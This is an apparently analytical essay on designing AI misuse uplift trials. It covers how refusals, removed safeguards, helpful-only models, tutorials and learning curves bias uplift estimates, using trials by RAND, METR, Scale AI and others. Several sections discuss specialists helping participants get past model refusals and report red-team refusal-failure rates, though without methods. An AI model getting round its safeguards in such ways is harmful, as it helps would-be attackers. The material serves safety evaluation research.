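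Giving no guidance suits a trial about typical people today, since they wouldn't get any either. It represents motivated actors poorly, because someone planning an attack would probably persist or look for a different model. Models vary widely in what they refuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a test of 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) gave answers that broke the test's rules 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%.

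General advice should only tell participants to make clear and honest requests. This mainly helps when a model has misunderstood a harmless question. Even innocent advice can lead to more refusals, though. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study of how models respond to people defending computer systems, found that models refused more often when users stated that they had authority to do the task. Staff should therefore test the advice on the trial's own model, as with the rest of the tutorial.

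Specialist help is a form of coaching, so it belongs in trials that measure the most any user could obtain. McCaslin and colleagues write that testing maximal performance may require either special access to models without safeguards or help getting past the safeguards. The specialist should deal only with the refusal. Staff also need to record how long each intervention takes. If a specialist solves in five minutes a problem that would have taken a novice three evenings alone, the trial overstates how fast that novice could work.

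Staff can remove safeguards by using a helpful-only model, which developers train to follow requests without refusing harmful ones, or by switching off the filters around an ordinary model. An ordinary model without filters may still decline requests because of its training. The extra training for a helpful-only model can make it less capable. McCaslin and colleagues point to OpenAI's o1, which scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. In the example above, if removing the safeguards cut the value of the model's help from 20 points to 18, the trial would find less uplift than one with specialist help. Running both versions on some harmless questions beforehand would show whether this is likely.

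### Which trials removed safeguards

| Trial | Safeguards | Help with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Safety classifiers off | Not reported |
| OpenAI | Off for experts, on for students | Some material in the lesson |
| Mouton and colleagues | On | Some material in the written guide |
| Aguirre and colleagues | On | Not reported in RAND's summary |
| Zhang | On | Not reported |

OpenAI gave the biology experts in its study a research version of GPT-4 that would answer risky questions, and gave the students the public version. Comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of the safeguards, because the experts also knew far more biology.

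The classifiers that Hong and colleagues had switched off are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Turning them off removed one obstacle, but the trial still didn't measure the models' full capabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues found that of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials for molecular cloning, 27 used the wrong DNA fragments in their last attempt, after a mix of bad advice and poor prompts. So a report that describes a trial as "without safeguards" shouldn't imply that participants got all the help the model could provide.

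### Refusals in RAND's hacking trial

RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute provides some of the clearest figures on how often participants meet refusals. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Half of them could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had up to eight hours, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), in which Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues later gave the same challenges to AI agents.

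The challenges made up three attack chains, each a series of steps that together form a complete attack. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The other results differed by skill tier:

| Effect of having AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points more | 5 percentage points more |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

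The uplift estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. If half of the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 of them, and chance could shift the gap between the arms by up to 22 points either way. An 18-point gain is therefore weak evidence on its own. The speed figures are even weaker evidence because they cover only people who finished. AI may have changed who finished, so the groups being compared may not be similar.

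Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. The term refers to AI's help with the task itself rather than preparation to use AI, and RAND's summary doesn't mention any such preparation.

Half of the participants with AI (about 39 people) had a model refuse at least one of their queries. Of those, 40% (about 16 people, or a fifth of the AI arm) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that refusals made participants less efficient.

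Working out how much the refusals reduced uplift is much harder. Suppose half of the novices with AI met refusals. If those refusals wiped out the whole benefit of AI, the other half must have gained 36 points on the easiest chain to produce an average gain of 18. If each refusal only delayed people by a few minutes, the average gain would have been about 18 without them too. Comparing people who met refusals with people who didn't wouldn't show how large the effect was. Participants who got further into an attack had more reason to ask about dangerous steps, so the people who met refusals could easily have been the more successful ones. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to a version without safeguards.

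### What the 89.6% figure counts

In the trial of computer-based biology problems by Scale AI and SecureBio, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, according to the results section of Zhang's paper. The abstract inaccurately says that these participants "reported little difficulty" in getting information with potential for misuse despite safeguards, which makes it seem that refusals hardly matter.

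The trial didn't ask participants directly about refusals. After each task, they wrote at least a paragraph of notes, with suggested questions about where they had got stuck and when the model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating. A language model then labelled the notes using a codebook that included a label for people who described struggling with safety filters or refusals. That label applied to 10.4% of the AI group, and the 89.6% is the share who didn't receive it.

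The 89.6% could include people who got a dangerous answer easily, people who never asked for anything a model would refuse, and people who met a refusal, gave up and wrote about something else. It would also include people who got a wrong answer without noticing. Zhang suggests that misleading answers may deter misuse better than refusals do, because they make people more confident while sending them in the wrong direction. If so, some of the people whom the safeguards hindered most would not have noticed a problem to report.

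The figure could therefore be very different from the rate at which people succeed against safeguards. Imagine 100 people with AI:

- 40 never ask for anything restricted.
- 25 ask for something restricted and get a correct answer.
- 35 ask and don't get one, but only 10 of them mention it in their notes.

Ninety per cent of these people gave no indication of difficulty, but only 25 of the 60 who asked for restricted information (42%) got it.

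The AI group's percentages in the underlying table match fractions of 77 (69 out of 77 is 89.6%), but only 57 people took part in the whole trial, so the unit may not be a person. Another label, "LLM refusal", applies to 24.7% of the AI group and 22.1% of the control group. It isn't a reliable count of refusals, because the control group had no model that could refuse them and the codebook doesn't define the label.

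The researchers also saw some of the models refuse. When they ran four models without participants on a long virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts. Participants could choose among several models, so even a true success rate for this trial wouldn't describe any one developer's safeguards.

Zhang concludes from the 89.6% that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. That goes well beyond the evidence, but the figure does suggest that refusals didn't block most participants most of the time. If they had, more than a tenth would probably have complained when asked what had frustrated them. The trial's platform logged almost every query, so a better measurement may be possible with existing data. Reviewers could pick out the requests for restricted information and mark each one as refused, answered wrongly or answered correctly.

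### Choosing for a release decision

A developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards should test it without them. Otherwise the safeguards could lower the measured uplift, and the developer might take the low result as a reason to remove them.

A developer that wants to know whether its existing safeguards are good enough could run the trial on the released product. But novices are poor testers of safeguards, and measuring the effect of safeguards this way takes a very large sample. In the worked example, 44% of the AI arm succeed with safeguards and no guidance, and 50% succeed without safeguards. A trial would need about 1,080 people in each of the two AI groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

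It would usually be better to run the uplift trial without safeguards, to estimate what the model adds, and have a separate team of specialists test how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The uplift figure will then be too high for the many would-be attackers whom a refusal would stop, which is a good reason to publish it next to the specialists' findings and call it an estimate of capability. McCaslin and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating models both with and without safeguards, though they are writing about benchmarks, where a second run costs far less than a second group of participants.

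Independent researchers may not have this option, because only the developer can remove the safeguards from a closed model. Access matters more now than it did for the 2025 trials. The *Cyber Weapon Index* from the consultancy Booz Allen, updated in October 2026, found that every US frontier provider it tested restricts models from carrying out attacks on their own, through refusals, platform screening or specially authorized access. A team that can't get such access can still run a useful trial by giving participants only general advice, as long as it presents the result as a test of the product.

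### Ethics review and what to publish

Participants who learn from specialists how to get past a model's refusals keep that skill after the trial, whereas staff can take back access to a helpful-only model on the last day. A trial with 100 people in the AI arm could teach the skill to all 100. For this reason alone, giving participants a helpful-only model is preferable to teaching them to get past refusals. Where specialist help is unavoidable, specialists should handle refusals themselves and not explain their methods.

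With its safeguards removed, a model may also answer participants' questions about things far more dangerous than the measured task. Staff can limit this risk by allowing access only on supervised devices, logging every conversation and telling participants beforehand that someone will read the logs. They also need a rule for when to end a participant's access.

McCaslin and colleagues advise submitting plans for uplift studies to an institutional review board (a committee that approves research on people) and setting up an expert advisory board. A trial that removes safeguards or helps participants bypass them probably needs both, because review boards mainly protect participants and the larger danger here may be to the public. The application should state which safeguards will be off, what participants could learn, and who can stop the trial.

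Zhang's ethics section covers participants' privacy and the confidentiality of the questions, and a separate impact statement defends the decision to publish. The statement acknowledges that the paper could draw bad actors' attention to what AI makes possible (an attention hazard), but argues that hiding the findings would leave governments and developers unprepared. It also notes that the paper leaves out operational detail. This is a reasonable position on publishing results, but it doesn't address what participants learned from the trial.

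Guidance on handling refusals is an information hazard because the same document would help a real attacker. But readers can't interpret the uplift figure without knowing roughly what help participants had. The standard by McCaslin and colleagues includes a compromise in its rules for benchmarks. Developers should state which safeguards were active, whether anyone tried to get past them and how hard. They may leave out methods that would help attackers if they share them with at least one outside body, such as a government AI safety institute. One of the standard's sample passages mentions 240 hours of effort over six weeks without explaining how any of the methods work.

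An uplift trial could follow the same approach. For the glowing bacteria, a public report might state that participants used the released model, that everyone in the AI arm got half a page of advice on clear requests, and that specialists gave no help. It would also give the number of people who met a refusal, the number who gave up on a question because of one, and the average time lost. If specialists did help, the report would add their total hours and their background. Staff should also keep any sensitive guidance in a separate document from the main tutorial, so they can publish the tutorial in full for other teams to reuse.

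## Allowing for learning during the trial

Participants keep learning to use a model after the tutorial ends. If they improve fastest at first and more slowly later, a trial that lasts an afternoon measures them before they have made most of their gains. A motivated actor could keep practicing for months.

### A simple model of learning

Suppose participants in the AI arm work through many short problems, one after another. A simple formula for their success rate is

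p(t) = P − (P − p0)e^(−t/τ)

where:

- *t* is the number of hours a participant has used the model
- *p(t)* is the chance of solving a problem after *t* hours
- *p0* is the chance for someone who has just started
- *P* is the ceiling, the chance after unlimited practice
- *e* is the constant 2.718
- *τ* (tau) is the learning time, the number of hours it takes to close 63% of the gap between *p0* and *P*

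At the start, the exponential term equals 1, so the formula gives *p0*. As the hours add up, the term shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches *P*.

A trial that lasts *T* hours reports the average of *p(t)* over that time. Only the exponential term changes with *t*, and its integral from 0 to *T* is τ(1 − e^(−T/τ)). Dividing by *T* gives:

average = P − (P − p0) × (τ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

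Take an invented case in which beginners solve 10% of the problems, fully practised users solve 30%, and τ is 20 hours. A five-hour trial averages

30 − 20 × (20/5) × (1 − e^(−0.25)) = 12.3%

If a four-hour tutorial counts fully as practice, participants start at 13.6% instead of 10%, and their average over the trial rises to 15.5%. In a 156-hour trial, the length of Active Site's, participants average 27.4% even without a tutorial. If the control arm solves 10% of the problems throughout, the measured uplift is 2.3 percentage points in the original trial without the tutorial, 5.5 with it, and 17.4 in the 156-hour trial, compared with 20 for a fully practised user.

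These results depend heavily on τ. The last column below shows a motivated actor with 180 hours of practice.

| τ | Five-hour trial | Five-hour trial after tutorial | 156-hour trial | After 180 hours of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 17.4% | 24.3% | 29.4% | 30.0% |
| 20 hours | 12.3% | 15.5% | 27.4% | 30.0% |
| 100 hours | 10.5% | 11.3% | 19.9% | 26.7% |

Misuse trials haven't established what τ is, so designers don't know which row applies to them. If τ is 5 hours, a half-day tutorial fixes most of the problem. If it is 100 hours, the tutorial makes almost no difference, and participants in even an eight-week trial fall well short of what a patient actor could do.

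The average also depends on which hours count as practice. Active Site's participants spent much of their time at the bench, and the AI arm's 23 prompts a day add up to about 900 over 39 sessions. If writing each prompt and reading the answer took two minutes, each participant used AI for about 30 hours. With τ at 20 hours, the average over 30 hours is only 19.6%.

Real learning is probably less smooth than this formula. Someone might improve suddenly when they first think of sending the model a photograph. Many trials also measure a single outcome at the end, such as a plate of glowing colonies, instead of a series of short problems. Participants in those trials can make mistakes early and still succeed, so the average may be too pessimistic.

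### Software developers and their hours with the tool

Some of the most detailed evidence on learning during a trial comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude models from early 2025.

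Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so inexperience could explain the slowdown. But staff gave them basic live training and checked that they could prompt Cursor, accept its changes and undo them. Staff also gave the developers feedback during the trial, which makes it harder to say how fast they would have learned alone.

If developers had been slow only because they were still learning the basics, the slowdown should have shrunk as they worked. Becker and colleagues dropped up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks and found a similar slowdown in the rest. They also found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of Cursor use, including hours from before the trial.

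This is evidence against very fast learning, but it isn't strong. The developers averaged only 8.5 AI tasks each (136 ÷ 16), so the analysis that drops eight per developer depends on the few who did the most. At about two hours a task, a typical developer got about 17 hours of practice. A flat curve over so few hours could mean there was little to learn, or that learning takes much longer. If τ were 100 hours, only 16% of the gap would close in 17 hours.

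The programmer Simon Willison preferred the second explanation. In a blog post, Willison (2025) argued that AI tools have a much steeper learning curve than most people expect, and that the developers were slower because they were still learning to use them. He pointed out that one of the developers who gained most from AI was also among the most experienced with Cursor. In the paper's analysis, the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use was about 25% faster with AI.

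That evidence later became much weaker. A second developer corrected an earlier answer, telling the researchers about more than 100 hours of Cursor use before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and adding their tasks to the group with over 50 hours of use moves that group's estimate from a 25% speedup to roughly zero.

Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, also replied to Willison. He noted that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools, so inexperience couldn't easily explain this trial's different result. More than 90% of the developers had used language models before, and reviewers had expected prompting to be the skill that mattered. But Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to develop, and that the trial provided little evidence about those. Willison agreed that no single factor was likely to explain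 the slowdown, but then suggested that the developers' deep knowledge of their own code mattered most.

Rush also raised the problem that people who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at working without it. In any trial with practised users, uplift would then grow with experience even if their results with AI stayed the same. Novices in a biology trial have no laboratory skills to lose, but heavy AI users may be out of practice at searching the web or reading a manual. Designers who recruit heavy users should check whether their control arm is unusually weak by comparing it with ordinary novices, perhaps in a small pilot.

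The size of the slowdown is not a good guide to misuse trials, because the participants were experts working on familiar code with models that are now far out of date. The more useful lesson is that data from 16 people working a few dozen hours each are not enough to find the shape of a learning curve.

### Selection effects in METR's follow-up

METR (2026) reported on a second trial in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial began in August 2025 with newer AI tools and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

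The returning developers went from slower with AI to apparently faster, and did better than the newcomers, but these numbers are not clear evidence of a learning curve. The tools had improved in the meantime, the newcomers worked on different kinds of projects, and only some of the original developers came back. Both intervals also include zero.

METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because of selection effects, which arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the refusals. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

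Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves half the time on 30 of them and 5% on the other 70. The true average saving is 18.5%. If the developer holds back from the trial 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most, the trial would measure a saving of only 10.6%. As developers get better with AI, they may discover more tasks on which it helps a lot and hold back more of them, so the measured saving could stay flat while the true saving grows.

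METR thinks its figures probably understate the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* adjusts for the missing tasks and developers and gets a speedup of about 20%. However, its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high number and doesn't offer the 20% as a best guess.

In a misuse trial, staff choose the tasks, so participants can't withhold any, but they can still decline to join. If half of the recruits will have to work without AI for eight weeks, the keenest AI users may be the most likely to decline. A trial that recruits experienced users may therefore end up with the ones who benefit least from AI.

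One way around this is to give everybody AI and the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which staff randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The same design could compare newly trained and practised users of a single model, though it couldn't measure their uplift.

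### New and experienced users of Claude

Usage data cover far more people than any trial. In its Economic Index report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) used data from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for its Claude models at least six months earlier with newer users.

The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, partly because they brought different tasks. The gap fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about 4 after further adjustment for the model, type of use and country. Longer-standing users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude to improve a piece of work, and less likely to hand over the whole job.

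A gain of 4 points would be small compared with what Expert L expected from six months of learning. But these conversations include many simple requests that a beginner can make well, so practice could matter more in a long technical project. The measure is also rough. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and Anthropic measured experience by time since sign-up, not hours of use, so someone who signed up a year ago and has used Claude twice counts as experienced.

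The gap might not reflect learning. People who sign up early may be more technical, and people who find a model useless tend to leave. Imagine that 100 people sign up and all have the same number of conversations. Half of them succeed in 75% of their conversations and half in 55%, so the average is 65%. Six months later, 42 of the first group and 18 of the second are still there, and the average has risen 4 points to 69% even though nobody has learned anything.

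Anthropic acknowledges both problems and fairly calls the results consistent with learning by doing, but they are equally consistent with the invented case above. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first week, including those who later left. Trials have the same problem on a smaller scale, because the average in the final week will look better if the participants who struggled most have dropped out.

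### Falling belief in the models at Active Site

Misuse trials provide one piece of evidence about change over time, though it concerns only participants' opinions. In Active Site's laboratory trial, AI users' belief that the models were helping them fell between week 2 and week 8. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models didn't meet participants' practical needs.

That may be right, but it doesn't show that participants had stopped getting better at using the models. They may have learned to notice wrong answers, which a tutorial tries to teach. The work also changed because staff released the tasks at different times. Participants who had got useful instructions for growing cells may have judged the models more harshly after struggling with molecular cloning.

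Beliefs are a poor measure of performance. After METR's first trial, the developers thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. If developers can be that wrong about work they have done for years, novices' opinions are weak evidence of their learning curve. But novices who lose faith in a model may stop practising with it, which could affect the curve. Staff can check for this by plotting use of the model week by week.

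### Practice periods and repeated tests

The most direct way to reduce the effect of early learning is to add a practice period that analysts leave out of the results. In the invented example where τ is 20 hours, 20 hours of unscored practice would raise the average in a five-hour trial from 12.3% to 23.5%. Closing 90% of the gap takes about 2.3 times τ, which is 46 hours in this example, but would be 12 hours if τ were 5 hours and 230 hours if τ were 100.

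Staff should fix the length of the practice period before the trial, along with the outcome measure. Participants should practise on unrelated tasks, for the same reason that tutorials use them. Deleting data from the first few days of the measured task is a poor substitute for practice, and it is impossible if the only outcome is a plate of colonies on the last day. Even when there is early data to delete, participants have by then learned about the task as well as the model, and the model's early advice may have shaped everything they did afterwards.

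A long practice period costs a lot, so it helps to know when people stop improving. Staff can find out by giving participants a fresh set of short problems at regular intervals. If the simple formula holds, three evenly spaced tests are enough to estimate the learning time:

τ = hours between tests ÷ ln(first gain ÷ second gain)

The invented participants would score 10%, 22.6% and 27.3% on tests at 0, 20 and 40 hours. The gains are 12.6 and 4.7 points, a ratio of about 2.7, which has a natural logarithm of about 1. Dividing the 20 hours between tests by 1 gives a τ of 20 hours.

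Chance variation can hide the second gain. If 100 people each attempt one problem per test, the gain has a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than the gain itself. With ten problems each per test, the standard error falls to about 2 points, assuming all the answers are independent. Staff also need to randomize which problems each person gets in each test, or an easy final test will look like learning. The tests should be short because taking them is also practice.

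Another option is to analyse results by hours of use. The hours should come from logs, since an apparent speedup in METR's data disappeared when one developer's misremembered hours were corrected. But, as with Active Site's usage data, heavy use may mean that someone was stuck. Comparing each participant's early and late results removes the effect of fixed differences between people, but not of changes in the task. Randomly assigning people to, say, 0, 10 or 40 hours of practice is better because it would show the effect of the extra hours. This seems the most promising way to measure τ for a misuse trial. Researchers could do this with harmless problems before the main trial and give everyone access to AI.

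### Task order in crossover designs

In a crossover design, the same people work both with and without AI. The order matters because people usually know more about the task in the second half. Suppose participants start with a 10% success rate, AI adds 10 percentage points, and experience with the task adds 6 in the second half.

| Order | Without AI | With AI | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
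| Without AI first | 10% | 26% | 16 points |
| With AI first | 16% | 20% | 4 points |

If everyone works without AI first, the trial overstates uplift by 6 points. If half start with AI and half without, the errors cancel and the average uplift is 10 points. Researchers have to assign the order at random. In METR's first trial, developers chose their own order after learning which tasks allowed AI, so they could have done the tasks without AI when they had more energy. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but couldn't rule it out.

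Even when the order is balanced, what people learn from the model can bias the result. If those who start with AI learn something that adds another 4 points to their later work without it, their apparent uplift drops to zero and the average to 8. A short crossover trial also needs a practice period as much as any other design, because its AI half covers only the first few hours of the learning curve.

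### Learning the task, learning the tool and model updates

When results in the AI arm improve over several weeks, participants may have learned the task, learned to use the model, or received a better model. Active Site's trial mixed all three. GPT-5 became available on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Participants could start the RNA task only from session 23, after weeks of laboratory work and model use. Hong and colleagues warn that this timing makes it hard to isolate the effects of AI on individual tasks.

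Updates can also make a model less useful. Expert N, a practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, described preparing a study with a public model that later began to refuse many more requests. The team could no longer access the earlier version. If such a change reaches all participants at once, the comparison with the control arm can remain valid, but it measures the effect of access to a product that changed during the trial.

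With the right comparison groups, staff can estimate how much each change contributed. Suppose that the AI arm's success rate on weekly test problems rises from 12% to 27%:

- The control arm rises from 10% to 16%, which suggests that learning the task accounts for 6 points.
- Newly trained recruits score 12% with the old model and 16% with the updated one, which suggests that the update accounts for 4 points.
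- That leaves 15 − 6 − 4 = 5 points for learning to use the model.

This calculation assumes that the effects add, which they might not. For instance, a model that explains things well could help people learn the task faster, and the calculation would count the faster learning as skill with the tool.

Keeping the model from changing is easier. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues they wanted developers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and to label every change. A fixed version is the right choice when the trial will inform a decision about releasing one particular model. A real actor would switch to a better model when one came out, which is a reason to test the new model in its own trial, with participants who have had time to practise with it.

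## Judging how far a result understates or overstates uplift

Readers of a finished trial can often work out whether the participants' preparation made the result understate or overstate uplift, and sometimes roughly by how much.

### One model, four uplift figures

Suppose that 10% of the control arm succeed in a new version of the trial with the glowing bacteria. Success in the AI arm depends on who uses the model and how much help they have:

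| Users in the AI arm | Success with AI | Uplift | Error if the target user is a motivated actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15% | 5 points | −15 points |
| After a tutorial | 22% | 12 points | −8 points |
| Motivated actor after months of practice | 30% | 20 points | 0 |
| With staff coaching | 45% | 35 points | +15 points |

The error is the uplift the trial measures minus the uplift the target user would get. For the tutorial, the error is 12 − 20 = −8 points, so the trial understates uplift.

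Errors of this size could change a decision. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with an uplift of 15 points or more, a trial with either untrained or briefly trained participants would lead it to release this model without those safeguards. If the threshold were 25 points, a trial with coached participants would lead it to add safeguards even though the motivated actor's uplift was below the threshold.

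The errors also depend on the target user. For a typical person today, the untrained result of 5 points could be right, in which case the tutorial would make the trial overstate uplift by 7 points.

Recruiting more people makes the result more precise for people who have had a tutorial, but it doesn't correct for the difference between them and motivated actors. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the tutorial result runs from about 2 to 22 points, which happens to include the motivated actor's 20. With 1,000 in each arm, the interval narrows to about 9 to 15 and excludes 20, so a reader who wanted to know about motivated actors could be more confident in a wrong answer.

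### When the errors change direction

Untrained users will usually get the least from a model and coached users the most, but there are exceptions. Each row below changes one thing in the example:

| What changes | Uplift the trial measures | Motivated actor's uplift | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised users trust the model too much, and only 12% of them succeed | 5 points (untrained) | 2 points | +3 points |
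| The coach's habits suit an older model, and only 24% of coached users succeed | 14 points (coached) | 20 points | −6 points |
| The tutorial leaks hints about the task to the AI arm, and 34% succeed | 24 points (tutorial) | 20 points | +4 points |
| Without AI, the motivated actor would study for months and have a 20% chance | 12 points (tutorial) | 10 points | +2 points |

The consultants who had a prompting overview may have done worse because they trusted the model too much. Readers should therefore look for evidence of how often the model gave bad advice and whether participants could tell when it did.

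A coach who learned on 2024 chatbots might tell participants to break the work into small questions and approve every answer, when a current agent might do better if given the whole job. Coached results are therefore an upper limit only for that coach's methods, though they are often treated as an upper limit on uplift in general.

The last row concerns the control arm. Volunteers without AI may give up after a few failed web searches, while someone planning an attack might read textbooks for half a year. If practice raises success both with and without AI, the trial can understate the danger the person poses while overstating how much of it comes from the model.

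### Novices who scored lower than the model alone

Scale AI and SecureBio's trial of computer-based biology problems found a large uplift, but it may still have understated what a skilled user could get. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and film answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. Most of them did a single long task, either with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a typical multiple-choice question to 13 hours for a virology design problem.

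Zhang reports an overall odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Starting from the control group's accuracy of about 5%:

- Odds without AI: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053
- Odds with AI: 0.053 × 4.16 = 0.219
- Accuracy with AI: 0.219 ÷ 1.219 = 18%

This fits the paper's estimate of just over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.5, not 4.16 as the abstract states. The uplift is about 13 percentage points, and the ends of the interval correspond to about 7 and 22 points.

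These participants are hard to place in the table of invented results. The paper describes no tutorial, though staff encouraged the AI group to use the models. The novices included people with prompt engineering experience and even "expert red teamers", but Zhang doesn't give separate results for them. The ten people who did the written tasks divided more than 200 questions among them, so each must have used the models on many tasks. The participants were probably more skilled with AI than the public, but nobody can tell how they compared with a motivated actor.

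Scores over time are also hard to interpret. Participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes. The AI group's scores rose during the task on most benchmarks, while the control group's barely changed, and Scale Labs says that the advantage from AI often grew as people spent longer on a task. A shorter trial would therefore probably have found less uplift. But participants with more time could also read more about the question, so rising scores within a task don't show that they were getting better at using the models. On the virology design problem, the AI group's scores fell slightly over time and averaged 53%, compared with 58% for the control group. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left the models less to add.

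The best evidence of unused capability is a comparison with models that answered alone:

| Test | Novices with AI | Best model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) | 0.278 | 0.211 |

On the first two tests, the models reached these scores from the plain question, with no worked examples. A novice who pasted every molecular biology question into the best model and copied its answers would have scored about twice as high as the participants did, so the participants were clearly leaving help unused.

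Training would not necessarily close the gap. Participants couldn't know in advance which model would score best. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 0.413, almost the same as the average model's 0.411. Poor prompting can't fully explain the gap, since the models reached their scores with plain questions. Zhang suggests that participants relied on the models too little. Most participants (83%) tried to verify the models' output at least once, and about half said they were unsure which model to believe.

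A tutorial that taught people to defer to the best model might have raised scores on these tests. But that model still missed about half of the molecular biology questions, and deferring to it would hurt performance on tasks where it was usually wrong. Teaching people when to trust a model is harder than teaching them to trust it more. The doctors in Pakistan still did worse than the model after 20 hours of training. A real project also doesn't come as a list of well-written questions with answer options. Someone who has to work out what to ask may be unable to match the model's test score, however well they have learned to use it.

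Humanity's Last Exam is the exception, because novices with AI beat the best model. Zhang takes this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. That is plausible, but the trial used only 18 questions from the exam, and the novices' score is equivalent to five right answers, compared with about four for the best model. A difference of about one answer is weak evidence for any explanation. A few participants also found exam questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data for that test early.

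Hong and colleagues think benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained novices, while their own trial may understate what more proficient novices could achieve. According to the METR post, outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Onboarding can't give participants those tools if the trial runs before they exist.

### RAND's retest with an agent

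RAND's hacking challenges show how much a result can change with better tools. Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from the original trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, including the attack chains that almost nobody in the trial had finished, for less than $20 in total model fees. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only to deal with frozen processes.

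If an agent can finish a job from a simple request, skill at writing prompts adds little, but users still have to know that the agent exists, install it and hand over the job. A trial without a tutorial would understate a motivated actor's uplift only slightly if untrained participants did all this, but could understate it by a lot if many didn't. Suppose that 90% of people who use an agent succeed, compared with 15% of those who stay in a chat window and 10% of controls. If only half of the untrained participants try the agent, their average success rate is 52.5%. The trial would measure an uplift of 42.5 percentage points, while a motivated actor who always used the agent would get 80. Ten minutes of teaching participants how to start an agent could reduce that gap more than several hours of teaching them to write prompts.

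The retest isn't an uplift trial, though, because no novices took part. At least three things changed at once:

| | Original trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Leading models of August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Tool | Chatbot | Agent that runs commands itself |
| User | Novices and technical volunteers | RAND researchers |

The researchers' prompts may have been simple enough for a novice to write, but the researchers already knew which tool to choose and could recognise a frozen process. They also saw one model use another model's progress on the same target, so not every run started from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That seems likely, but to measure it, researchers would need to give the agent to people like those in the original trial. To separate the model's effect from the tool's,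 they could also run the new models as chatbots and the 2025 models as agents.

A hacking contest at the university William & Mary comes closer to separating these changes. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 contestants who had 24 hours, a chat assistant and a choice of Claude models. The researchers also tested four agent programs with three of the same models. The agents solved these numbers of the contest's 17 new challenges:

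| Agent program | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With Sonnet 4.5, switching from the worst program to the best raised the number of solved challenges from 3 to 12. With the best program, switching from the weakest model to Sonnet 4.5 produced the same increase. Neither increase came from users becoming more skilled, so a reader comparing an old trial with a new one should rule out changes in the program and the model before attributing a higher result to onboarding.

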